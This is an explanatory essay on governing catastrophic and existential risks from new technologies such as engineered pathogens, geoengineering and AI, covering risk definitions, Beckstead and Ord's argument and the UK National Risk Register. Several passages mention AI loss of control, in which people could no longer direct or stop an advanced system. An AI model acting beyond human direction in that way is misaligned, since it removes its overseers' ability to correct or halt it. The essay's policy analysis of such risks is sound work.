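# Managing catastrophic risk from emerging technologies alongside innovation

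## What catastrophic risk from new technology means

Catastrophic risk from new technology is the chance that an invention, or how people use it, will seriously harm civilisation worldwide. The subject lies between disaster planning and technology policy, and much of its vocabulary comes from philosophers. It concerns emerging technologies, which are new or changing fast, so their uses, benefits and harms are still largely unknown. Biologists can redesign viruses, which helps them make vaccines but could also produce a pathogen worse than any in nature. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, might cool a warming planet, but it might also disrupt rainfall across continents. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up science and medicine, but some of the people who build it fear losing control of it.

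In all of these cases, somebody has to decide before the evidence is in. A government that waits for proof of disaster may get it only when the disaster happens. But forbidding the work gives up benefits that may be large, and the government may never learn whether the danger was real.

Technology's past success is a limited guide to its catastrophic risks. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that the benefits of technology as a whole have far exceeded its everyday risks. Over the past few centuries, people have come to live longer and earn more. But everyday risks happen often enough for people to count them. Ord suggested that a scientist might need a thousand trials and at least ten occurrences to pin down a one per cent chance. Nobody can repeat the history of civilisation to collect that data, and people cannot learn from a mistake that leaves them no chance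 to try again.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

The UN's disaster agency, UNDRR, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Storing an engineered influenza virus is a hazard even if the virus never leaves its freezer. The probability is the chance that it escapes and spreads within some stated period. The consequence is the harm if it does, which depends on the virus and on what the UN definitions in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* call exposure (the people and assets in the hazard's path) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them easier to harm). A country with a stock of vaccine is less vulnerable, so the same hazard has a smaller consequence there than in a neighbouring country without one.

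Risk combines probability and consequence, usually by multiplication:

risk = probability × consequence

Suppose a pandemic that would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting in any year. Multiplying the two numbers gives 80,000 expected deaths a year. This is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A disease that reliably kills 80,000 people every year has the same expected toll, but living with it would be very different. The pandemic is a tail risk, a chance of an outcome at the extreme end of the distribution, far worse than the typical one.

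Unlike asteroids, technologies bring benefits as well as risks. In an assessment for the US government, the American research organisation RAND (2024) uses the term net risk for the risk that remains after accounting for a technology's benefits and existing safeguards. RAND applies the term to AI and to climate change, where geoengineering might lower the danger. The idea is less useful for supervolcanoes, which have no benefits to society to weigh against the harm.

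This arithmetic requires a probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure them. An insurer with decades of fire records faces risk in Knight's sense. It cannot predict which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can set a premium. By Knight's definition, most possible catastrophes from new technology involve uncertainty, though people still call them risks.

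Deep uncertainty is worse still, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds that people may also not know or agree on which model describes the system or how to value the results. Virologists faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when some of them set out to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, some experts saw a real danger of catastrophic spread and others disputed it. Comparisons with better-known processes gave, at best, a very weak upper limit on the probability. The US government suspended funding while the assessment went on.

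### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In 2022 the US Congress defined two terms in law (U.S. Code, title 6, section 821). Existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the broader risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress listed emerging technologies as a source of such threats, along with pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, and ordered a new assessment every ten years.

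Philosophers tend to use existential risk in a wider sense. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and by severity, and reserves the word existential for crushing harms that affect all or almost all future generations. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes three outcomes that humanity could become locked into: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation fixed in some terrible form. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one scholar who limits the term to extinction, although they cite two other works that call this narrow definition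 the most common one.

Three imaginary disasters pull the definitions apart.

| Case | Existential risk as extinction (US statute) | Existential risk as permanent loss of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Global catastrophic risk (US statute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10% of people | No | No, unless it sets off a collapse without recovery | Yes |
| A tyranny takes over the world and lasts | No | Yes, if it is permanent | Probably, on a broad reading |
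| Civilisation collapses and recovers after 500 years | No | No in hindsight; unclear at the time | Yes |

The pandemic is the easiest to classify because similar ones have happened before. According to HuffPost, the influenza of 1918 killed as many as one in twenty people, and the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one in six. Humanity survived all of them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom calls this kind of risk endurable, meaning that it may cause great destruction but people can recover or find ways to cope.

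Some writers prefer a numerical threshold to the statute's loose wording. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, sets it at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact, as quoted by ScienceAlert. RAND discusses a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza meets only the lower threshold. So does cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year but is not usually considered a global catastrophe. RAND infers that the lower threshold is tacitly meant for new events with a sudden onset.

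A lasting world tyranny can count as an existential risk in one sense but not the other. It need not cause extinction, so it falls outside the statute's definition, but Bostrom and Ord both count it if it is permanent. It probably fits the statute's other category, since a world without freedom is a civilisation set back. A planner who counted only deaths and economic losses could still miss it, because an efficient tyranny might keep the power stations running and the economy growing. RAND guarded against this by tracking ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability as well as deaths. Human capability includes people's control over their own environment.

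The word "permanent" is hard to apply when recovery is unlikely but possible. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a world dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has not destroyed any of it. Greaves thinks this is the wrong answer and prefers to measure the loss of expected value. If a free future has value V and a future under the dictatorship has a value of roughly zero, the takeover reduces expected value to about 0.01 × V, a loss of about 99 per cent. By this measure, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if rebels later succeed.

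Hindsight matters just as much for the collapse. It is plainly a global catastrophe, since perhaps twenty generations would live and die in the ruins. But if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, 500 years is one part in two million of the remaining time, and a definition based on permanent loss excludes the collapse. Survivors in year ten could not know whether their collapse was temporary or permanent. RAND reports low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether humanity would recover from a collapse of civilisation. An analyst working before the event therefore has to treat any such collapse as possibly existential and ask how likely recovery is.

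The definition of catastrophic risk affects which policies officials have reason to support. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater, because the surviving one per cent could continue human history. An official who agrees with Parfit has reason to fund measures that help some people survive and rebuild, such as remote shelters. An official whose mandate is global catastrophic risk has more reason to fund vaccines and hospital capacity, which save lives in a pandemic of any size. If the mandate covers extinction alone, no official is responsible for considering a tyranny that AI surveillance makes impossible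 to overthrow. The wide definition includes that scenario, but it requires a judgement about which futures are desirable. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that such a judgement ties the field to one group's values.

### Why control tends to come late

A clear definition does not help much if nobody can act on it in time. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time they know, firms have built factories and customers have formed habits, so both have reasons to resist change.

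Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went through both stages. For decades, manufacturers sold them as safe refrigerants and aerosol propellants. In the 1970s, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere. By then, whole industries relied on CFCs, and governments did not agree on binding international cuts until 1987. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this as the usual course when scientists find a new mechanism of harm. Scientists have honest doubts at first, people with money at stake add their own, and controls are introduced slowly.

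The pacing problem is a related complaint that law changes more slowly than technology. This lag does not depend on ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, even though regulators have familiar tools for controlling pollution like car exhaust. Even a law that legislators pass promptly can go out of date, because its wording is fixed while researchers keep developing the technology it describes.

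In their strongest form, these two ideas imply that control is impossible, which the record since the 1970s contradicts. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma. Yet the same article counts civilian nuclear power as a success of risk management, because engineers built several independent layers of safety into plants whose failures they could not fully predict. The one large commercial reactor failure in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has a projected death toll of zero. The article acknowledges that a few decades may be too short a time to judge a risk of very rare disasters. Late control also worked for car pollution, because the air did not suddenly reach a state from which it could not recover. An engineered pathogen that spreads by itself might leave no chance for late control.

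### Why protection is undersupplied

Even with the knowledge and legal authority to reduce these risks, countries must still settle who pays. A lower chance of an engineered pandemic is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a programme of laboratory inspections costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's people. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population that funded the programme alone would pay $10 billion for $5 billion of protection. It would decline and hope that another country paid, even though the programme would leave the world as a whole $90 billion better off. China or India, each with about a sixth of the world's people, would get back some $17 billion and might go ahead alone. But either would stop adding inspections once another dollar of spending gave its own citizens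 less than a dollar of protection, however much it helped everyone else. As a result, the world usually gets some protection, but too little.

Markets do no better, because a company that prevents a pandemic cannot charge everyone who benefits. Companies also have strong incentives to take risks. The benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to its owners and buyers, while the harms come later and fall on everybody. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than the public would choose.

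A government that is willing to pay for protection may still not be safe if it acts alone. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on these risks, points out that no single country can shield its citizens from a global danger. Strict rules in one place may leave the riskiest work to whoever complies least, a worry that Fitch put to Ord. Many of the people with most to lose cannot contribute at all. Ord's reply focused on people not yet born, who have no vote on what governments do today and no money to offer.

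## The argument for treating existential risk as a separate problem within innovation policy

Ord raised this concern for future generations in the 2014 annual report of Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser. The report, Walport's first, was an unlikely place for it, because he had subtitled it *Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It* and used much of it to warn against needless caution.

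Walport's co-author was Claire Craig, who directed the Government Office for Science. In *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) argue that a country has to accept some risk because it cannot do without innovation. Innovation drives growth and health, and people also need it to deal with dangers they already face. When they wrote, Ebola was spreading through West Africa and companies were rushing to develop vaccines. Turning down a new technology carries its own risks, so they want officials to weigh the harms of inaction as carefully as the harms of action. They also want debate to focus on particular uses of a technology. For genetic modification, that means asking which gene is involved, in which organism and for what purpose, rather than whether the technology as a whole is good or bad.

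Existential risk fits awkwardly into this scheme. Walport and Craig urge caution about what they call the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology might set off an unforeseen chain of events and threaten the human race. They reply that people opened that box when they discovered fire. But they allow an exception for a "very narrow class of risk", high-impact events that are conceivable in principle but about which there is little evidence. They want officials to scan the horizon constantly for such events.

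Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote the chapter on that class of risk. It appeared in a companion volume of evidence, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014). The volume carries a notice that the contributions "do not represent policy of any government or organisation", and Walport calls the chapters their authors' personal views in the foreword.

### The argument in outline

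Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, use existential risk in Bostrom's wide sense, which is not limited to extinction. They agree with Walport and Craig about the past. Over 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80 years. Those figures already reflect the harm from industrial accidents and unforeseen side effects, and the balance is still overwhelmingly positive.

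Their second premise is that this balance cannot include the harm from a disaster that has never happened. The third is that human-made threats to humanity's survival now exceed natural ones. The fourth is that trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe, fails when a single error is final. They conclude that governments should investigate possible existential risks and prepare responses while the threats and the remedies are still "highly uncertain or speculative".

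The second premise needs some care, because a good record is evidence against tail risks high enough that they would probably have caused a catastrophe by now. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a global nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 10 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding it for that long would be 0.9 to the power of 81, or about 1 in 5,000, so that estimate is almost certainly too high. But if the chance had been 1 per cent a year, the probability would be 44 per cent, and the absence of a war would be unsurprising. We therefore cannot use the record to distinguish a 1 per cent annual risk, which most people would find intolerable, from a negligible one.

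A new technology has no track record from which to estimate its risk. We can use the record of older technologies instead, as Walport and Craig do with fire and metalworking, but this helps only if the new technology resembles the old ones. A pathogen can spread, as fire does, but it can also evolve and be carried by people who have no symptoms.

### Comparing natural and human-made risk

Beckstead and Ord base their limit on natural extinction risk on how long humans have survived. If the chance of extinction in each century is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. *Homo erectus*, which they call our closest ancestor, lasted about 18,000 centuries.

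| Assumed risk per century | Length of survival | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 centuries (*Homo sapiens*) | 1.8% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 18,000 centuries (*Homo erectus*) | 2.7% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 centuries (both together) | 1.8% |

Beckstead and Ord say the first two results are less than 2 per cent. The second is not, although it would be if the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* were added, as they may have intended. The error doesn't affect the argument.

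The 1.8 per cent is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the natural risk were 1 in 500 per century, not the chance that the risk is 1 in 500. A risk of 1 in 2,000 per century would have given our species a 37 per cent chance of lasting this long, so our survival for 2,000 centuries cannot rule it out.

Five years later, Ord returned to the problem with two colleagues in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving *t* years e^(−μt), and asked how high μ could be before humanity's survival so far became extremely unlikely compared with a world where the rate is close to zero.

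Any extinction rate above 1 in 14,000 a year would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years, so such rates can be treated as all but impossible. Rejecting any rate that gives a chance of survival below one in ten lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying that weaker standard to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives 1 in 870,000. Per century, the three limits are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. The first is looser than the 2014 figure of 1 in 500 because it comes with far more confidence. The fossil record also suggests a low rate, with 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

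An obvious objection is that only survivors can look back. If an asteroid had killed everyone 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to include it in the calculation, so a long and quiet history might be luck.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. Suppose this ability arises by chance and normally takes a million years to develop. Suppose also that the world is so dangerous that species like ours typically die out within 1,000 years. The few species that developed the ability would have done so quickly, so their scientists would find a history of only about 1,000 years, whereas human scientists find one of at least 200,000 years. In this model, survivorship weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science normally develops.

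The reply fails if science takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every species that developed it would then look back on a long history, even in a very dangerous world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap suggests that chance affected the timing, although making art is far from being able to date fossils. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and denies that these unobservable histories bias estimates from the historical record at all.

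More seriously, the calculation covers only extinction, and only from dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Beckstead and Ord's definition also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and civilisation is only about 100 centuries old. Even if natural events had a 1 in 500 chance of destroying it in each century, it would have had an 82 per cent chance of lasting until now. The fact that hunter-gatherers survived an eruption is little evidence that a world dependent on power grids and container ships would survive the same one. Modern travel can also make a natural disease more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but their limits still help to test claims that the risk is now higher. Anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it at least 14 times, and perhaps 870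 times.

The evidence on human-made risk is much thinner. Beckstead and Ord rely on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy later recalled that the odds of nuclear war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the lower figure and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. That gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. They admit that the human-made side of this comparison is far more speculative. Kennedy was giving an impression, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year.

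Their conclusion still looks right for extinction, mainly because the natural risk is so low that even a small human-made risk could exceed it. The comparison is therefore a reason for governments to worry about engineered pathogens before asteroids, but it does not show how much they should worry about either.

### Where trial and error stops working

Disasters have done much to shape British safety rules. Walport and Craig mention the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the fire at King's Cross station in London, all of which led to inquiries and reforms. In each case, there were still engineers and passengers to benefit from the lessons. An extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, and a permanent collapse might leave survivors who understood exactly what had gone wrong but could do nothing about it.

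Beckstead and Ord drew on *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief they had written with Bostrom and others a few months earlier. The brief presents the nuclear age as a warning against relying on experience. Nuclear fission was the first technology that could destroy most of the world's population, and people have avoided that outcome so far partly through luck.

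People can still learn a lot from errors that don't cause an existential catastrophe. In 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a disease that does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a version that killed 60 per cent of them, including mice that were immune to the original. Two years later, a team led by Mark Buller raised the figure to 100 per cent, but also found treatments that protected the animals. Without any human deaths, scientists learned that engineering could defeat immunity and learned something about how to respond.

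Such experiments can create the danger they are meant to explain. Beckstead and Ord describe the dispute over research that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the research helped with vaccines and with watching for new outbreaks. Opponents replied that it did little for vaccines, and that laboratories took too long to collect and sequence natural samples for it to help much with surveillance. Small trials can replace some of the missing experience, but somebody has to decide beforehand which ones are safe enough to run, and trials on animals cannot show how a society would behave if its hospitals failed.

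### Difficulties for regulators and politicians

Beckstead and Ord list four features that make existential risks hard to regulate. The first is the size of the stakes, which can make the expected loss unacceptable even when the probability is tiny. The Future of Humanity Institute illustrates this with world output of $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future output is worth more than $2,000 trillion today. If a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would destroy a tenth of that value, the expected loss is $200 billion a year. The probability is the weak part of this calculation, but a probability ten times smaller would still give an expected loss of $20 billion a year.

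The technologies are also likely to be hard to control. A nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard, whereas a small group might one day engineer a virus with modest equipment. A third difficulty is that the technologies may develop quickly. Only six years passed between Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons and the bombing of Hiroshima, so a government that waits for a technology to mature may have no time to write rules. A fourth difficulty is that trial and error fails for existential risks.

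Protecting the world from existential risk is politically difficult partly because it is a public good, so each country gets only part of the benefit of what it spends. Agreement is also hard because any protective measure is speculative. Private investors can each bet on their own view of the future, but governments that want to share the cost of protection have to settle on one. The costs of regulation fall on regulators and a few industries, which notice them and lobby, while the benefits are spread across everyone, including many people not yet born, and are largely invisible when the rules work.

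The point about lobbying seems to contradict Walport and Craig, who describe regulators as leaning toward caution. In their account, regulators will probably be in deep trouble if they approve something harmful, but will likely suffer no consequences if they block something useful. They give the example of patients with uncommon diseases, who go without new drugs because development has become so expensive.

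Both descriptions can be true. Officials fear blame for harms the public has seen before, such as a drug's bad side effects, and may well be too strict about them. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past victims or campaigners, and any blame for the regulator would come too late. An agency could easily demand ten years of trials for a skin cream while nobody checked who was ordering synthetic DNA. This may be the best reason to treat existential risk as a separate problem, because a general push for more or less caution would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

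Beckstead and Ord ask for fairly modest measures: research, intelligence on how people might misuse new technologies, adaptable regulation, and a place for existential risk in horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of new threats. The policy brief adds an independent review modelled on the Stern Review, which assessed the economics of climate change for the British government, and a confidential channel for scientists with safety concerns. It also proposes requiring laboratories that do dangerous work to insure against catastrophic accidents, so that they bear some of the cost of the risk.

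### Which risks are plausible enough

If the stakes are large enough, almost any story about the end of the world could seem to require action. Beckstead and Ord guard against this by demanding precautions only against risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility", though they do not say where that baseline lies.

Engineered pathogens meet any reasonable threshold for separate treatment as an existential risk. Researchers have made one virus more lethal in mice and another more transmissible in ferrets, though nobody has shown that both traits can be combined in a virus that infects people. Geoengineering probably meets the threshold too, since scientists know that sulphate particles cool the planet but don't understand their side effects well.

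In 2014, the risk from artificial intelligence was especially hard to judge. A panel of leading researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009 had been sceptical overall about a large-scale loss of control. Beckstead and Ord complain that the panel gave no reasons and invited nobody who was worried. They contrast its view with a survey in which some AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome well above zero, and conclude that it is "impossible to rule out the possibility of a genuine risk".

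Asking only whether a risk can be ruled out is a much weaker test than scientific plausibility, because people cannot rule out hostile aliens either. It is enough to justify what Beckstead and Ord want done about AI, which is further study and a place in horizon scanning, but it would be a poor basis for banning a field of research. The test becomes usable if more burdensome responses require stronger support, so that a coherent mechanism is enough to justify a research grant, while a prohibition needs experimental evidence or a strong theoretical argument. Beckstead and Ord do not spell this out, and without some such scale, officials could use the same test to justify dismissing or acting on almost any risk.

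### Baum's great downside dilemma

Beckstead and Ord end by hoping to realise all the gains from new technology while keeping existential risk to "an absolute minimum". Sometimes these aims conflict. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) considers choices in which success would greatly improve the human condition and failure could end civilisation. He compares them to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a healthy, comfortable person would refuse but someone broke and seriously ill might accept.

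Baum finds two historical cases. In one, some of the physicists preparing the first nuclear test in 1945 worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They calculated that the chance was exceptionally small, and the team went ahead with the test. A report on the question dated a year later still called further work "highly desirable". The episode is close to what Beckstead and Ord recommend, because the physicists investigated an irreversible mistake before anyone could make it. It also shows the limits of the method, since they could not check by experiment whether their reasoning had missed something.

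The other case is the radio message that astronomers sent from Arecibo in Puerto Rico in 1974, towards stars 25,000 light years away. A reply could bring knowledge or invaders, but it cannot arrive for about 50,000 years, so nobody knows whether sending the message was safe. The example fits Baum's definition loosely, because without a reply the message has only modest educational value and does not greatly improve the human condition.

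Baum's examples from emerging technology fit better. Injecting particles into the stratosphere, a form of geoengineering, could cool the Earth, but the particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly when the survivors were least able to cope. Baum thinks civilisation might survive ordinary warming but collapse under this sudden kind. If so, he would lean towards refusing geoengineering, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption, though he says nobody yet knows enough to decide.

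With advanced AI, he raises the opposite concern, that refusing the technology might be the more dangerous choice. Suppose launching a system carried a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else without it. These invented numbers take Walport and Craig's point about the harms of inaction to its extreme.

Much therefore depends on how desperate people are when they have to choose, and governments can reduce that desperation in advance. They can fund technologies that offer large benefits without the catastrophic risk, such as nuclear fusion or more efficient energy use. They can also cut greenhouse gas emissions, which would make ordinary warming milder and reduce the sudden rise in temperature if anyone started injecting particles and then had to stop.

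## How national governments assess extreme risks

Before a government can reduce a risk, officials have to identify it and rank it against others that need money from the same budget, such as floods, strikes and power cuts. In the United Kingdom, officials regularly score dozens of possible emergencies on one chart. In the United States, Congress instead ordered a study in 2022 devoted to worldwide catastrophe.

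The British process centres on the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, but the government also publishes a version for emergency planners and businesses. The latest version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. The government's companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives a total of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

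### A pandemic on the UK register

A pandemic shows how the process works, and it is also the risk on which events have tested the register hardest.

UK officials first ask whether an event is plausible enough to include in the classified risk assessment. According to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they generally need evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will happen in the next year. For an attack, they can rely instead on credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. The description comes from an edition of the assessment that looked only two years ahead, so the current test may differ.

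Officials then score the risk of a pandemic using a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planning for the most likely pandemic would leave hospitals short of beds in a bad one, and no country could afford to prepare for the worst one imaginable. In the 2026 scenario, an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", makes up to half the population of about 69 million ill, or some 35 million people.

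Likelihood means the chance that this scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years for malicious risks, because such threats can change much faster. Analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Each risk is then placed in one of five likelihood bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. The top band starts as low as 25 per cent because officials regard everything in the assessment as fairly unlikely. Disease X is in the fourth band, at 5 to 25 per cent.

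Impact also runs from 1 to 5. Officials score seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the results. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), level 1 means one to eight deaths, and the upper limit rises about fivefold with each level. Indicators for level 5, "catastrophic", are more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties and an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds. The 2026 edition seems to use the same scale, since the figures for "moderate" risks in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* match level 3 in the 2025 table. Disease X is rated level 5.

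Experts from universities, industry and charities then challenge the assessment alongside specialists inside government. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) lists their tasks, including adding missing information, pointing out uncertainty and helping to resolve inconsistent scores. But the department responsible for a risk makes the original estimate, so the experts are correcting an official view rather than forming their own. Each score also gets a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines extending from the risk's dot on the chart.

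### Rare disasters on a five-year scale

The register's probability bands are better suited to floods than to extinction. If a risk is constant and has probability *p* over a century, its probability over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/100). Solving for *p* converts the register's bands into risks per century.

| Likelihood score | Chance in five years | Equivalent chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
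| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under about 4% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | About 4–18% |
| 3 | 1–5% | About 18–64% |
| 4 | 5–25% | About 64–99.7% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 99.7% |

A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance per century has about a 0.005 per cent chance of happening in five years. That is one-fortieth of the top of the lowest band, and it would only just meet the minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year. Extinction from natural causes might fall below that minimum, because the lowest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limits on its likelihood is 1 in 870,000 a year.

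Ord's estimate of existential risk, defined broadly to include permanent collapse, is far higher, at 1 in 6 over the next century. This equals only 0.9 per cent over five years, which falls in the second-lowest band. The estimate also combines all causes, whereas officials score each one separately, so most of the individual risks it includes would fall into the lowest band.

These conversions assume the risk is spread evenly over the century. If most of it comes from a technology that arrives in 2050, the chance in the next five years is even lower. A planner who looks only five years ahead would see little reason to prepare until most of the time to prepare had passed.

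The impact scale is also capped, so a disaster that barely reaches level 5, the top level, gets the same score as human extinction. If the thresholds for deaths kept rising fivefold with each level, the death of everyone in the UK would be level 11, and the death of everyone on Earth would be level 14.

Suppose one disaster would kill 2,000 people in the UK and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in five years. Another would kill all 69 million people there and has a 0.005 per cent chance. Both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they share a box on the chart, although the expected toll is 2 deaths for the first and about 3,450 for the second.

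This matters less for the register's main purpose, helping people respond to emergencies. The government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties and the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and response teams for use whatever the cause. Someone deciding how many generators a hospital needs would gain nothing from a separate level for extinction. But the register is a poor guide to spending on prevention, where the difference between 2,000 deaths and 69 million matters a great deal.

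### Chronic risks and loss of control of AI

The UK's National Risk Register covers acute risks, meaning events that may need an emergency response. In 2025 the government published a separate study of slower-moving risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It describes 26 long-term challenges, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the expansion of engineering biology.

Staff at the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science gathered evidence, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore possible futures, and mapped how one risk might worsen another. One map links frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to biological weapons that it might help someone design. The two offices did not assign probabilities to these risks because they considered such assessments less effective for problems that last for years and affect whole systems.

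The AI entry also covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, a possible arms race and the risk that progress will outpace safety measures. It does not mention loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an advanced system, although many writers on existential risk worry about this AI scenario most.

In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control. The UK government's guide to the register's July edition still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and describes it as able to worsen acute risks, for instance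 by automating cyberattacks.

The chronic label makes sense for unemployment or a slow loss of trust in the news. It suits loss of control less well, because that could happen suddenly and then need an emergency response, if any response could still work. The departmental register shows that some officials have considered the scenario, but as long as it stays off the national chart, the government does not have to rank it publicly against a pandemic or a power cut.

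### What Covid-19 exposed

British officials had ranked pandemics among the most serious risks for years before 2020. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report, they scored both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood in the 2017 risk register. They thought influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For emerging diseases, including new coronaviruses, they expected several thousand people to develop symptoms and up to 100 to die. In the House of Lords (2023) debate on the report, a speaker put the Covid-19 death toll at about 211,000.

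That toll is well within the range for influenza, so officials had imagined a disaster of about the right size but caused by the wrong disease. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the committee that the government had paid "monomaniacal attention" to pandemic flu. But officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016, in Exercise Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020.

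Exercise Cygnus, a larger rehearsal the same year, found that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic either. The committee concluded that the government had not acted on the exercise's main lessons before Covid-19 arrived. Better forecasting would not have been enough, because officials already had a serious warning about the disease they did expect.

The House of Lords committee thought the assessment's method was biased against unlikely disasters with a high impact, and poor at dealing with failures that set off other failures. It also objected to the assessment's secrecy, which kept information from local emergency services and businesses that needed it.

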